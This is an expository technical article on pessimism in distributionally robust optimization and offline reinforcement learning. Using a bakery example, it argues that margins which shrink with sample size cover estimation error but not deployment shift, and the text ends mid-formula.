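# Estimation error versus distribution shift in data-calibrated pessimism

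## Two gaps between the data and deployment

Many decisions are based on past records, as when a shop sets its orders from last year's sales or an engineer trains a robot on logs of earlier runs. These records are finite, and the conditions the decision will face may differ from those in which the records were collected. A common precaution is pessimism, which means choosing the option that does best under unfavourable but plausible assumptions. In practice, the decision maker estimates the value of each option, subtracts a safety margin and picks the option with the highest result. Many methods make this margin smaller as the amount of data grows.

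There is a good reason to subtract a margin from each estimate. Suppose that ten options are equally good and each estimate has some random error. The option with the highest estimate is then very probably one that was overestimated, so on average it will turn out worse than its estimate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the mathematics of such cautious decisions, note that several fields discovered this effect independently. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, and machine-learning researchers call it overfitting. The effect weakens as data accumulate, so a margin that shrinks with more data is a sensible response. Whether that margin also protects against changes in the world is a separate question.

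### Terms

For example, a bakery might decide each evening how many loaves to bake, using a log of daily demand in one town. The source distribution is the one that produced the data, here the town's pattern of demand over the logged period. The deployment distribution is the one that applies when the bakery uses its decision, which may be demand in the same town next year or in a second town where the owner opens a branch. The bakery observes neither distribution directly. It has only the sample, which mathematicians treat as a distribution by giving each of the n logged days a weight of 1/n.

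An ambiguity set is the set of distributions against which the bakery wants protection, usually a ball around the sample. The radius is the size of that ball, in a stated distance between distributions. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then picks the decision x that solves

minimise over x: the largest value of E_P[loss(x, Z)] over all P in the ambiguity set,

where Z is the uncertain quantity (tomorrow's demand) and E_P is the average under the distribution P. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a stock-ordering problem much like the bakery's, with only the mean and variance of demand known.

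A penalty, which some papers call a bonus, is an amount subtracted from an estimated value because the estimate is uncertain. A ball often has the same effect, so the same questions apply to both. For a ball in Wasserstein distance, which the next subsection defines, the worst-case expected loss is at most the average loss on the sample plus the radius times L, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the outcome. If each loaf too many or too few costs the bakery at most 2 euros, a radius of 5 loaves adds at most 10 euros a day to the estimated loss.

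A certificate is a stated bound on loss or error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. For example, the bakery's certificate might state that, with probability 95%, the expected daily loss of the chosen plan is at most 40 euros, provided that the logged days are independent draws from the same distribution as future days. This condition is easy to overlook, but if it fails in the second town, the 95% guarantee does not apply there.

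### Distances between distributions

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under them. If the bakery records only whether each day is busy, and 70% of days are busy in the first town and 90% in the second, the distance is 0.20.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(A, B) is the average, over outcomes drawn from A, of the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. For the two towns, with natural logarithms, KL(first, second) is about 0.15 and KL(second, first) is about 0.12, so the order of the arguments matters. The divergence is infinite if A gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under B.

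The type 1 Wasserstein distance, the simplest form, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to moving one pile of sand into the shape of another with the least effort. If the second town's demand is always 10 loaves a day higher than the first town's, the Wasserstein distance is 10 loaves.

These distances can differ greatly for the same two distributions. Suppose one town buys exactly 100 loaves every day and another exactly 101. The two distributions share no outcome, so their total variation is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. Their Wasserstein distance is one loaf. A radius therefore means little unless we know which distance it uses, and radii that use different distances cannot be compared by size.

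### Estimation error and deployment shift

The distance that matters to the bakery runs from its sample to the deployment distribution. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are true metrics: among other things, they obey the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Taking the detour through the source distribution gives

d(sample, deployment) ≤ d(sample, source) + d(source, deployment).

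The first term on the right is estimation error, the gap between a finite sample and the source distribution. The second is deployment shift, the gap between the source and deployment distributions.

Only estimation error depends on the length of the log. Suppose the true share of busy days is 70% in the first town and 90% in the second, and days are independent. A log of 10 days will typically miss the 70% by about 14 percentage points, a log of 1,000 days by about 1.4, and a log of 100,000 days by about 0.14. The gap between the towns is 20 points however long the log is. The two errors can partly cancel, since a short log that happened to show 80% busy days would be closer to the second town's share than the first town's true share is. But the same inequality, rearranged, also gives a lower bound: the distance from sample to deployment is at least the shift minus the estimation error.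 As the log grows, this distance approaches 20 points.

This causes a problem when the radius is computed from sample size. With 10 days of data, a ball wide enough to contain the first town's distribution with high probability may well happen to contain the second town's too, but with 1,000 days it almost certainly does not. More data from the first town shrink the ball and centre it more accurately on that town's distribution, while the new branch will operate in the second town.

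KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as the bakery example shows. Suppose a ten-day log contains five busy days, so the sample share is 50%. KL(sample, source) is then about 0.09 and KL(source, deployment) about 0.15, which add up to 0.24, but KL(sample, deployment) is about 0.51. The inequality also fails with the arguments reversed, where the sum is about 0.20 and the direct divergence about 0.37. Adding a KL allowance for sampling to a KL allowance for shift therefore does not, in general, guarantee that the total is large enough to cover both gaps.

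Estimation error falls with n in any of these distances for the busy-or-not log, but for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as temperature, it depends on the distance. With continuous outcomes, the sample puts all of its weight on a finite list of values to which the source gives probability zero. Total variation between the two is then 1 however long the log, and KL divergence from source to sample is infinite. According to *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), KL balls around the sample typically fail as confidence sets for this kind of reason, because they contain the unknown distribution with probability zero. In Wasserstein distance, the sample does converge to the source as n grows, although slowly when each record has many coordinates.

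In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish the same two gaps among the things that can go wrong after a decision. Overfitting arises because the sample differs from the distribution that generated it, and distributional shift arises because the deployment environment differs from that distribution. They treat contaminated data, where outliers or measurement errors corrupt the log, as a separate problem with its own methods. (If "source" means whatever actually produced the records, contamination is also a difference between source and deployment.) They write that it is natural to let the radius go to zero as the sample grows when guarding against overfitting. For an unknown shift, the radius may also depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk, and choosing it is "not purely a statistical problem".

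A theorem from August 2026 carries the split over from distances to losses. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, consider the plain method that minimises the average loss on the sample, with no margin at all. They ask how much worse its decision does in deployment than the best decision available there. If outcomes and losses are bounded and the loss changes by at most L per unit of outcome, then with probability at least 1 − δ this excess loss is at most

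L · W(source, deployment) + (J_source − J_deployment) + 24C/√n + 2M · √(log(2/δ) / 2n).

W is the Wasserstein distance, J is the lowest expected loss any decision can achieve in the named environment, C measures how rich the set of possible decisions is, and M is the largest possible loss. The last two terms are statistical error, and quadrupling the sample size n halves them. The earlier terms do not contain n.

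Li and colleagues give a small example in which the loss at deployment equals the shift term, so that part of the upper bound is not always loose. The loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and every source observation is z = 1, so there is nothing to estimate. The method learns x = 1, which has zero loss at the source. If z = 1.2 at deployment, that decision has a loss of 0.2, which is the full Wasserstein distance (L is 1 here). The decision x = 5/6 would have had zero loss at deployment, but more source data would not have helped the method find it, because every observation would still be z = 1.

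Li and colleagues also observe that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius to vanish as n grows, so the method guards against overfitting but not against a shift of any real size. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (October 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. Its valid radius is the sum of a calibration error and an error from approximating a distribution by simulated scenarios. Both errors, and therefore the radius, go to zero as the calibration sample and the number of scenarios grow. The radius covers error in estimating the distribution that the calibration sample came from. That may be enough if the method is used on the same population, but the radius makes no allowance for later changes in conditions.

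### What "distribution shift" can mean

The phrase covers several different events, and some confusion in the literature comes from this. Write x for what the decision maker sees beforehand (weather, day of the week), a for the action taken (say, an afternoon discount) and y for the outcome (sales). The probability of a logged record factors as

p(x, a, y) = p(x) · π(a | x) · p(y | x, a),

where π is the policy, the rule that links situations to actions. Each factor can change while the others stay put.

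- **Change in inputs.** p(x) changes. The second town has more rain, but a rainy Tuesday sells as many loaves there as in the first. The usual name is covariate shift.
- **Change in the outcome given the inputs.** p(y | x, a) changes. A supermarket opens across the road, and the same rainy Tuesday with the same discount now sells fewer loaves.
- **Policy-induced shift.** π changes. The former manager gave a discount on one day in fifty and the new rule gives one on every slow day. Customers are the same people with the same habits.

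Changes in the inputs and changes in how the outcome depends on them are both deployment shift, because in both cases the world differs from the one that produced the data. They can occur together, as they generally do under label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes. Changes in the inputs are easier to detect. The bakery can see from a weather record that the second town is wetter before it sells anything there, but it learns about a changed response to the weather only from sales.

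Policy-induced shift, by contrast, leaves the world unchanged, but the new policy leads to parts of it that the log covers thinly. When decisions are sequential, different actions also lead to different situations, but the rules that connect action to result stay the same. More data of the same kind can therefore help. If the old manager gave a discount on one day in fifty, a log of 5,000 days contains about a hundred discount days, enough for a fair estimate of what discounts do, though a longer log won't help if he never gave one. The problem is fundamentally estimation error, concentrated where the new policy leads, and a penalty based on how often the log contains an action is a reasonable response.

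This third meaning is the usual one in offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that derives a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed log, without further trials. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe pessimism as the field's general principle for overcoming "distributional shift", by which they mean the trouble caused by a finite, fixed data set. They note that ordinary offline methods implicitly require the log to come from the real environment of use. Their counterexample is robotics, where engineers train in a simulator and deploy on a physical machine. The policy that filled the log then differs from the policy the robot learns, and the simulated physics also differs from the real physics. Standard pessimism deals only with the policy mismatch.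 Their method is "doubly" pessimistic because it adds a worst case over perturbed environments to the usual caution about estimates.

So a paper can correctly say, by its own definitions, that its method handles distribution shift, even if it assumes that the world never changes. A reader who takes "distribution shift" in its everyday sense will think the method offers protection that the paper does not claim.

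To interpret a cautious method's margin, one needs to know which gap it measures and where the number comes from. One can usually identify the gap by asking whether the margin would go to zero if the log from the same source grew without limit. If it would, it measures estimation error. If it would not, it may measure deployment shift, but it may also stay positive simply because someone fixed it by hand. It measures deployment shift only if the number is based on evidence about how far environments differ, such as records from several towns or several years, or on an explicit judgement about the change to expect. The source sample alone cannot supply that evidence. Li and colleagues cite earlier work for the general point that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is impossible without information about the shift beyond the training sample.

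## Ambiguity sets whose radius shrinks with sample size

A common way to size an ambiguity set is to make it just large enough to contain the source distribution with high probability. The decision maker chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 5%, and a theorem about sampling error gives the radius for that probability and the sample size. The radius therefore measures the gap between the sample and the source distribution.

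### Wasserstein balls

In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume n independent draws from an unknown distribution, each consisting of d numbers, such as one day's demand for each of a bakery's d products. They also assume that extreme outcomes are rare enough that, for some exponent a above 1, the expected value of exp(‖z‖^a) is finite, where ‖z‖ is the size of the outcome z. Bounded outcomes always meet this condition.

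The main tool is a concentration inequality, which limits the probability that a sample lies far from its source. They take theirs from earlier work by Fournier and Guillin. For any distance ε up to 1,

Pr[W(sample, source) ≥ ε] ≤ c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n · ε^max(2,d)),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on d and on how quickly the tails of the source distribution thin out. The inequality gives a failure probability for each distance. To get a distance for a chosen failure probability β, they set the right-hand side equal to β and solve for ε:

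radius = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂ · n))^(1/max(2,d)).

The radius is therefore of order n^(−1/max(2,d)). When d = 2, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent is different for very small samples, where the formula would give a radius above 1.

With probability at least 1 − β, the ball around the sample contains the source distribution. When it does, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the expected loss under the source for all decisions simultaneously. This includes the decision the method picked after looking at the data, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate the guarantee. The chosen decision's worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on its expected loss in the source environment with probability at least 1 − β.

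Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that the margin vanishes as the sample grows, which they regard as a merit. If β falls at a suitable rate (they suggest exp(−√n)), the certificate converges to the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the source. Their proof uses a lemma that any sequence formed by taking one distribution from each successive ball converges to the source, even if each is the most unfavourable in its ball. Any fixed deployment distribution other than the source therefore lies outside the ball once the sample is large enough.

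How fast the radius shrinks depends heavily on the dimension. The radius falls as 1/√n with one product but only as n^(−1/10) with ten, so halving it takes four times the data in the first case and 2^10 = 1,024 times in the second. A bakery with ten products and a log of 100 days would need 102,400 days, or about 280 years, to halve its radius. This is because turning the source into the sample requires moving probability from every possible outcome to some logged day, and in ten dimensions the nearest logged day is usually far away. Halving the spacing between points in each of ten directions takes 2^10 times as many points. Blanchet and colleagues describe this as the curse of dimensionality and note that radii chosen this way make decisions too conservative in practice.

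In some problems the ball changes the certificate but not the decision. Suppose that each loaf too many or too few costs the bakery exactly 2 euros, and that demand has no upper limit. The worst case then adds 2 euros times the radius to the expected loss of every possible order, so the bakery bakes the same number of loaves with or without the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit the general observation to Vishal Gupta, suggest that it may explain why plain averaging does surprisingly well in such problems. The ball's only practical use to such a bakery is the certificate, so it matters a good deal which environment the certificate refers to.

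### Divergence balls

The sample gives each of the n logged days a weight of 1/n, and a KL ball around it contains every set of weights P on those days for which KL(sample, P) is at most the radius. The worst case shifts weight towards the days with high losses.

The right radius depends on what the ball has to cover. If demand can take k values, the ball contains the whole source distribution with probability of about 95% in large samples when its radius is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. (A chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom is the sum of m squared independent standard normal variables.) But a certificate for a given decision concerns only one number, the decision's expected loss. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) argues that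 one degree of freedom is then enough. For k = 20, the two quantiles are about 30.1 and 3.84, so the radius falls from 15.1/n to 1.92/n.

Lam checked this by simulating a stock-ordering problem. He fixed the order at 30 units, drew 30 days of demand, computed the lowest and highest expected loss over the ball, and recorded whether the true expected loss lay between them. He repeated this 1,000 times for each of several values of k, with a target coverage of 95%. With the larger radius, the interval contained the true value in 99.6% of runs at k = 5 and in every run at k = 10 or more. With one degree of freedom, coverage stayed within about one percentage point of the target.

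Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, show what such a ball does to the estimated loss. For large n, the worst case over the ball is approximately

average loss on the sample + √(ρ · variance of the loss / n),

where ρ is the chi-squared quantile and the KL radius is ρ/2n. With ρ = 3.84 the second term is 1.96 standard errors, the margin in a textbook 95% confidence interval. If only an upper bound is of interest, ρ drops to 2.71 and the margin to 1.64 standard errors. The radius falls as 1/n while the margin falls as 1/√n, because the worst case grows with the square root of the radius. Kuhn and colleagues place these results in the theory of empirical likelihood, which Owen introduced in 1988 and which builds confidence intervals by re-weighting observations in this way.

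One degree of freedom is right for a decision the bakery fixes in advance. To cover all decisions at once, Lam needs a somewhat larger number, which he derives from the maximum of a family of chi-squared variables. Duchi and colleagues show that one degree of freedom is also enough for the lowest achievable expected loss, provided only one decision achieves it.

The smaller ball gives a valid certificate even though it often does not contain the source distribution, and never does when outcomes are continuous. Lam notes this, and it is harmless for his purpose because the certificate only has to bound one average under the source. It becomes a limitation when moving to a second town. If customers there sometimes buy more loaves than anyone in the first town ever did, no ball of this kind contains their demand, whatever its radius. The worst-case expected loss also cannot exceed the largest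 loss in the log.

### What the theorems assume about future data

All of these results concern "out-of-sample" performance, by which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn mean the expected loss on a new, independent draw from the same distribution as the log. Lam also assumes independent draws from one distribution and bounds a mean under that distribution.

Duchi and colleagues relax the independence assumption by allowing today's demand to depend on yesterday's, as long as the dependence fades quickly and the sequence is stationary, meaning that its distribution is the same at every date. Their theory still applies if a wet week depresses sales for several days in a row, but not if the town's population grows each year, because demand in year five then has a different distribution from demand in year one.

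Each theorem assumes that future data come from the source distribution, and none gives a probability that the certificate holds in a town with a different distribution.

### More data, and a certificate further from the truth

For example, the bakery records a loss of 1 on each day it runs out of bread and 0 on every other day. In the first town it runs out on 10% of days, and the log happens to show exactly 10%. In the second town it will run out on 15% of days. The total variation distance between the two towns' loss distributions is 0.05, and the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.15.

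Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent losses between 0 and 1. The probability that the logged average falls short of the true average by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). As with the Wasserstein radius, one sets this equal to the failure probability and solves. For 5%, the margin is

t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

The certificate is the logged average plus this margin. The table's last column gives the probability that a new log from the first town, with its own random share of bad days, yields a certificate of at least 0.15.

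| Days in the log | Margin | Certificate if the log shows 0.10 | Chance that the certificate reaches 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.222 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.139 | about 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.112 | practically zero |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 0.101 | practically zero |

With 100 days of data, the certificate covers the second town's expected loss only because the bakery knows so little about the first town. The margin falls below 0.05 at about 600 days. After that, if the logged loss is 10%, the certificate is below the second town's expected loss. With a million days, the certificate is 0.101, and the second town's expected loss is almost 50% higher.

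The same problem appears when the bound is fixed and the confidence changes with sample size. Suppose the owner wants to know whether expected loss is at most 0.14, and the logged average is 0.10. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average is too low by 0.04 or more is at most about 4% with 1,000 days of data, and about 1 in 80 trillion with 10,000 days. Both figures are correct for the first town, but an owner who applies them to the second will grow more confident, as data accumulates, that expected loss there is at most 0.14, which is false.

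A statistically tighter bound wrongly excludes the second town's loss with less data. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable loss possible, whereas the KL ball uses the variance in the log. The KL divergence from the logged 10% to the second town's 15% is about 0.0109, and the one-sided 95% radius is 1.35/n, so the KL certificate excludes the second town's loss after about 124 days, compared with 600 for the Hoeffding certificate. Both methods are valid under their theorems' assumptions, and the KL ball is better if the bakery stays in the first town.

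Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study an ambiguity set with two separate allowances: a KL radius for sampling error and a total variation level for corruption or shift. Only the KL radius should shrink as the log gets longer. In the bakery's case, a fixed allowance of 0.05 would keep the certificate above 0.15 at every sample size, but the bakery cannot get that number from the first town's log.

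### Cross-validation

In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping rather than by their own formula. The formula's constants make the ball larger than necessary, the certificate can hold even when the source lies outside the ball, and the formula ignores everything about the data except the sample size. A defender of data-calibrated margins might hope that cross-validation also solves the problem of shift, because it tests each candidate radius on data that the method has not seen.

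In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the log at random into five parts. For each part, the analyst uses the other four to compute a decision for every candidate radius, then picks the radius whose decision has the lowest average loss on the part left out. The final radius is the average of the five picks. Because all five parts come from the first town, the procedure finds a radius that works well on new days there. In the stock-out example, the analyst can't learn from any part of the log that the second town's rate is 15%.

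Simulations in the same paper support this. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market with ten assets and chose portfolios that balance average return against heavy losses. For a fixed sample size, performance on new data first improved as the radius grew and then got worse, so an intermediate radius was best. They estimated it by cross-validation and by holding out a fifth of the data. They also used the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the log, to find the smallest radius whose certificate would hold with a chosen probability. Averaged over 200 simulated data sets, all these radii fell towards zero as the sample size n grew, roughly as 1/√n.

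They had written the simulated distribution themselves, so they could also compute the best radius directly, and it fell towards zero as well. This rules out imperfect tuning by cross-validation as the explanation for the shrinking radius. Someone who knew the source distribution completely, and wanted the best performance in that environment, would also choose a smaller ball for a larger sample, because extra caution hurts performance more than it helps as the sample average becomes accurate.

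In these tests, the bootstrap certificates held more often than their 75% and 90% targets required. This is good evidence about estimation error but not about distribution shift, because the simulated market never changed between the sample and the test.

Random folds can hide a change that is present in the log. If demand rises steadily over three years, each random fold contains days from all three, so the part left out looks much like the rest. Leaving out the last year as a block would expose the trend. With logs from several towns, the analyst can leave out one town at a time, so that the chosen radius reflects differences between towns.

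### Large radii in high dimension

The second reply is that the Wasserstein ball may be big enough to cover moderate shifts too, even though the formula for its radius measures estimation error. With ten or more dimensions, the radius shrinks so slowly that this may hold at any realistic sample size.

A radius that shrinks with sample size can still cover a distribution shift for a long time. Suppose a bakery sells ten products and loses 2 euros for each loaf too many or too few, and distance is measured in total loaves across the products. If the formula gives a radius of 5 loaves at 100 days, it adds a margin of 10 euros to the certificate. A shift of 4 loaves can raise the expected loss by at most 8 euros, so the margin covers it (ignoring the sampling error in the average loss, which is small by comparison). At the rate n^(−1/10), the radius falls below 4 loaves after about 930 days.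 If the shift is only 2 loaves, the margin remains sufficient for about 950,000 days, or 2,600 years.

The radius depends on the sample size, the failure probability, the number of products and the tails of demand, but not on the size of the shift. Two bakeries whose logs are alike get the same radius, even if one opens its branch across the street and the other in a different country. If a bakery starts recording an eleventh product, its radius shrinks more slowly from then on, although the second town is no more different than before. A bakery with a single product gets the fast rate of 1/√n, but a shift can be just as large for one product as for ten.

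The protection is also weakest in the methods that analysts are most likely to use, because these methods remove the excess radius that provided it by accident. The radii that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tuned on their ten assets fell as about 1/√n, and they call the n^(−1/10) rate too pessimistic in practice. Newer theory also supports smaller radii. One rule that Blanchet and colleagues describe requires only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best decision as the source, rather than the source itself, which allows a much smaller radius. Li and colleagues cite results for this rule and for linear models in which a radius of order 1/√n suffices, whatever the dimension. At that rate, the ten-product bakery's 5-loaf radius falls below 4 loaves after 156 days and below 2 loaves after 625.

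Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the effect of the ball with ordinary sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. If the radius shrinks fast enough, the ball makes no difference in large samples. At a critical rate, its effect is about as large as the sampling error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, its effect is much larger than the sampling error. They note that the common practice of making the ball large enough to contain the source typically has this last result. They advise using such a large ball only if one expects the deployment environment to differ substantially from the observed one, for reasons beyond ordinary statistical noise.

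The large radius can then be justified, but by a belief about the second town rather than by the concentration inequality. An owner who holds that belief should derive the radius from it, and would have no reason to shrink that part of the margin just because another year of records arrives from the first town.

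## Penalties from visit counts in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning often uses a penalty that depends on how many times the log contains each action, because a radius computed from the total sample size does not reflect differences between actions. A log of past decisions may hold ten thousand records of one action and three of another, so their estimates need very different margins.

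The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each of H steps, the decision maker sees a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The next state s′ is then drawn from a distribution P(s′ | s, a), called the transition. For a bakery that sells yesterday's loaves at half price, the state might be the stock left at closing time and the action the number of loaves to bake. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over the H steps. The analyst has to estimate the transitions from the log.

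### Rarely logged actions

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain what goes wrong without a penalty, using the simplest case of one state and one step. If single rewards have variance 1, an action's average logged reward has variance 1/N(a) around its true mean, where N(a) is the number of records of that action. The fewer records an action has, the more easily it can look much better than it is, and a rule that takes the highest average will tend to pick such an action, which is the optimizer's curse again.

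Suppose the bakery's app has shown one offer to 10,000 customers and fifty other offers to one customer each. The first offer earns 0.50 euros per customer on average, the others earn nothing on average, and single results have a standard deviation of 1 euro. The highest of the fifty single results will be about 2.25 euros on average, so a rule that picks the highest observed average without a penalty will almost certainly reject the first offer. If the rule subtracts 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of customers shown that offer, the first offer scores about 0.47. Another offer can then beat it only with a single result above 3.47 euros, and the chance that any of the fifty does so is about 1.3%.

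Rules of this kind use a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus a penalty of order 1/√N(s, a). In the sequential case, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. At each step they estimate an action's value as its reward plus the estimated value of the next state, subtract the penalty Γ(s, a), and choose the action with the highest result. With probability at least 1 − ξ, Γ must exceed the estimation error for all states, actions and steps at once. For transitions that are linear in a known list of features φ(s, a), they use

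Γ(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the log plus the identity matrix, and β depends on the number of features, the horizon H and the chosen confidence. If every state-action pair has its own feature, Λ is a diagonal matrix of visit counts plus one, and the penalty is β/√(N(s, a) + 1).

They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty the best policy would accumulate. In the one-step case, if every average lies within its margin of the true value, the chosen offer's true value is at least its penalised score. The chosen offer has the highest penalised score, so its score is at least the best offer's. The best offer's penalised score is in turn at least its true value minus twice its margin. For the bakery, all 51 averages lie within their margins with a probability of about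 87%, and the shortfall is then at most 2 × 3/√10,000 = 0.06 euros per customer. This bound depends only on the records of the best offer, although the analyst doesn't know in advance which offer that is.

This theorem holds whichever actions the log contains, even if they were chosen adversarially. But the rewards and next states in the log must come from the same decision process in which the policy is later evaluated. Jin and colleagues call this assumption minimal, which is fair when the only concern is that the log has too little data, but it also rules out any deployment shift.

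### Coverage as a multiplier

The count penalty deals with policy-induced shift. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures this shift with a coefficient C*, based on the ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. If the log was filled by an expert who follows the best policy, C* is 1. If the best policy always gives a discount and the former manager gave one on one day in fifty, C* is 50.

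In the one-state case, the shortfall of the lower-confidence-bound rule is of order √(C*/N), up to logarithmic factors. With C* = 50, the analyst needs fifty times as many records to get the same bound as with an expert's log. In sequential problems the bound also depends on the number of states and the horizon, but for any fixed C* it still goes to zero as N grows. If the log contains no discounts, C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

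Policy-induced shift multiplies the estimation error, so enough data can make its effect small. In the bound by Li, Mao and colleagues for a changed environment, by contrast, the shift was a separate term that did not contain the sample size.

Even with fixed transitions, the penalty is not always the best way to use logged data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that in one-state problems where more than half of the records contain the best action, the error from choosing the most frequent action falls exponentially with N. They also prove that the lower-confidence-bound rule cannot be optimal for every C* unless the analyst knows in advance roughly where C* lies.

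### Two actions and a changed transition

Suppose a log contains 10,000 records of action A and 2,500 of action B. A succeeds with probability 0.80, and its reward is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. B's average reward is 0.75 regardless of the next state. For simplicity, assume the logged averages equal the true ones. With a penalty of 1/√N, where N is the number of records of an action, A scores 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and B scores 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. The rule selects A, which is the correct choice in the environment that produced the log.

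If the transition in deployment can differ from the logged one by up to 0.10 in total variation, A's worst-case success probability is 0.70. With the margins for both shift and visit counts subtracted, A scores 0.69 and B still scores 0.73, so B ranks higher. With unlimited data, the count penalties vanish and the scores are 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, so B still ranks higher.

With unlimited data and no allowance for shift, the rule compares 0.80 for A with 0.75 for B and picks A, leaving no safety margin. If A's success probability in deployment is 0.70, each decision is 0.05 less likely to succeed than it would be with B.

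More data can make the choice worse here. With 200 records of A, its count penalty would have been 0.071, and the rule would have picked B. Collecting thousands more records of A in the same environment would switch the choice to A, which would do worse than B if the shift occurred. The penalty reflects how often someone took an action in the past, which is a poor guide to how its results would change elsewhere. In this log, the penalty favours the fragile action, A, whose lead grows from 0.05 in the raw averages to 0.06 in the penalised scores.

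If nothing changes, B earns 0.05 less per decision than A. With unlimited data, the worst-case rule picks A if the allowance is below 0.05 and B if it is above 0.05, so the choice depends on the allowance, which the log does not contain.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process extends such an allowance to sequences of decisions. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, credit the framework to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Each state and action has an ambiguity set, usually a ball around the nominal transition, which produced the log. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected total reward under any transitions in these sets.

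Researchers usually let the worst case differ freely between states, actions and steps, an assumption called rectangularity. One can then work backwards as before:

robust value of (s, a) = reward + lowest expected robust value of the next state, over all distributions in the ball around P(· | s, a).

If the best next state starts with a probability of at least ρ, the worst case in a total variation ball of radius ρ moves a probability of ρ from that state to the worst one. The expected value then falls by ρ times the difference between the two states' values. For action A, it falls by 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 0.10.

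The effect of a radius on each transition compounds over a long task. A plan that needs five successes in a row, each with probability 0.95, works 77% of the time. With a radius of 0.05 at every step, the worst-case probability of each success is 0.90, and the plan works 59% of the time. Rectangularity lets every step take its worst-case probability at once, which may be worse than what a real change in the environment would do.

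Shi and Chi combine such sets with a count penalty. They point out that logs often come from a period when conditions were different. Their algorithm takes three inputs: the log, the rewards and the size σ of a KL ball. It estimates the transitions from logged frequencies and computes robust values backwards. At each step it also subtracts

b(s, a) = min{ c · (H/σ) · √( log(KHS/δ) / (p · N(s, a)) ), H },

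where K is the number of logged episodes, S the number of states, δ a failure probability, c a constant, and p the smallest positive estimated probability of any next state. The product p · N(s, a) is simply the number of times the log shows the rarest next state that it contains for this pair. A pair with no records gets the full penalty H, the largest total reward possible.

The ordinary penalty would not be enough here because, as Shi and Chi note, the robust value is strongly nonlinear in the transition probabilities. The worst case over a KL ball puts extra weight on bad next states, so a small error in the estimated probability of a rare but very bad state can change the robust value considerably.

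The algorithm therefore uses two margins. The penalty b goes to zero as visits accumulate, while σ stays at the value the user chose. Oddly, a smaller σ makes b larger, up to the cap H. The paper's lower bound on the data that any method needs has no corresponding factor when σ is small, so this increase may come from the analysis rather than the problem itself.

No value of σ covers an outcome that the nominal transition rules out, such as a fall down the stairs for a robot trained in a simulated building without stairs. The KL balls around a sample have the same limitation.

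### Double pessimism

Visit counts are useful when there are few states. If the state is a camera image, or the stock of ten products, most states in deployment will have no records at all. Engineers then need another measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble of networks. The double pessimism method of Blanchet and colleagues uses a confidence region of whole models. It has five steps:

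1. Start from a class of candidate models and take the one under which the logged transitions are most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate.
2. Form a confidence region around it. The region contains every candidate whose predictions are close to the estimate's on the logged states and actions. The allowed average squared distance is of order 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of logged trajectories.
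3. Place a robust set around each model in the region, for instance all transitions within a total variation distance ρ of it. The radius ρ does not depend on n.
4. For each policy, find its lowest value over all models in the region and all transitions in their robust sets.
5. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

In symbols, the score of a policy π is

min over P in the confidence region, min over Q in the robust set of P, of V(π, Q),

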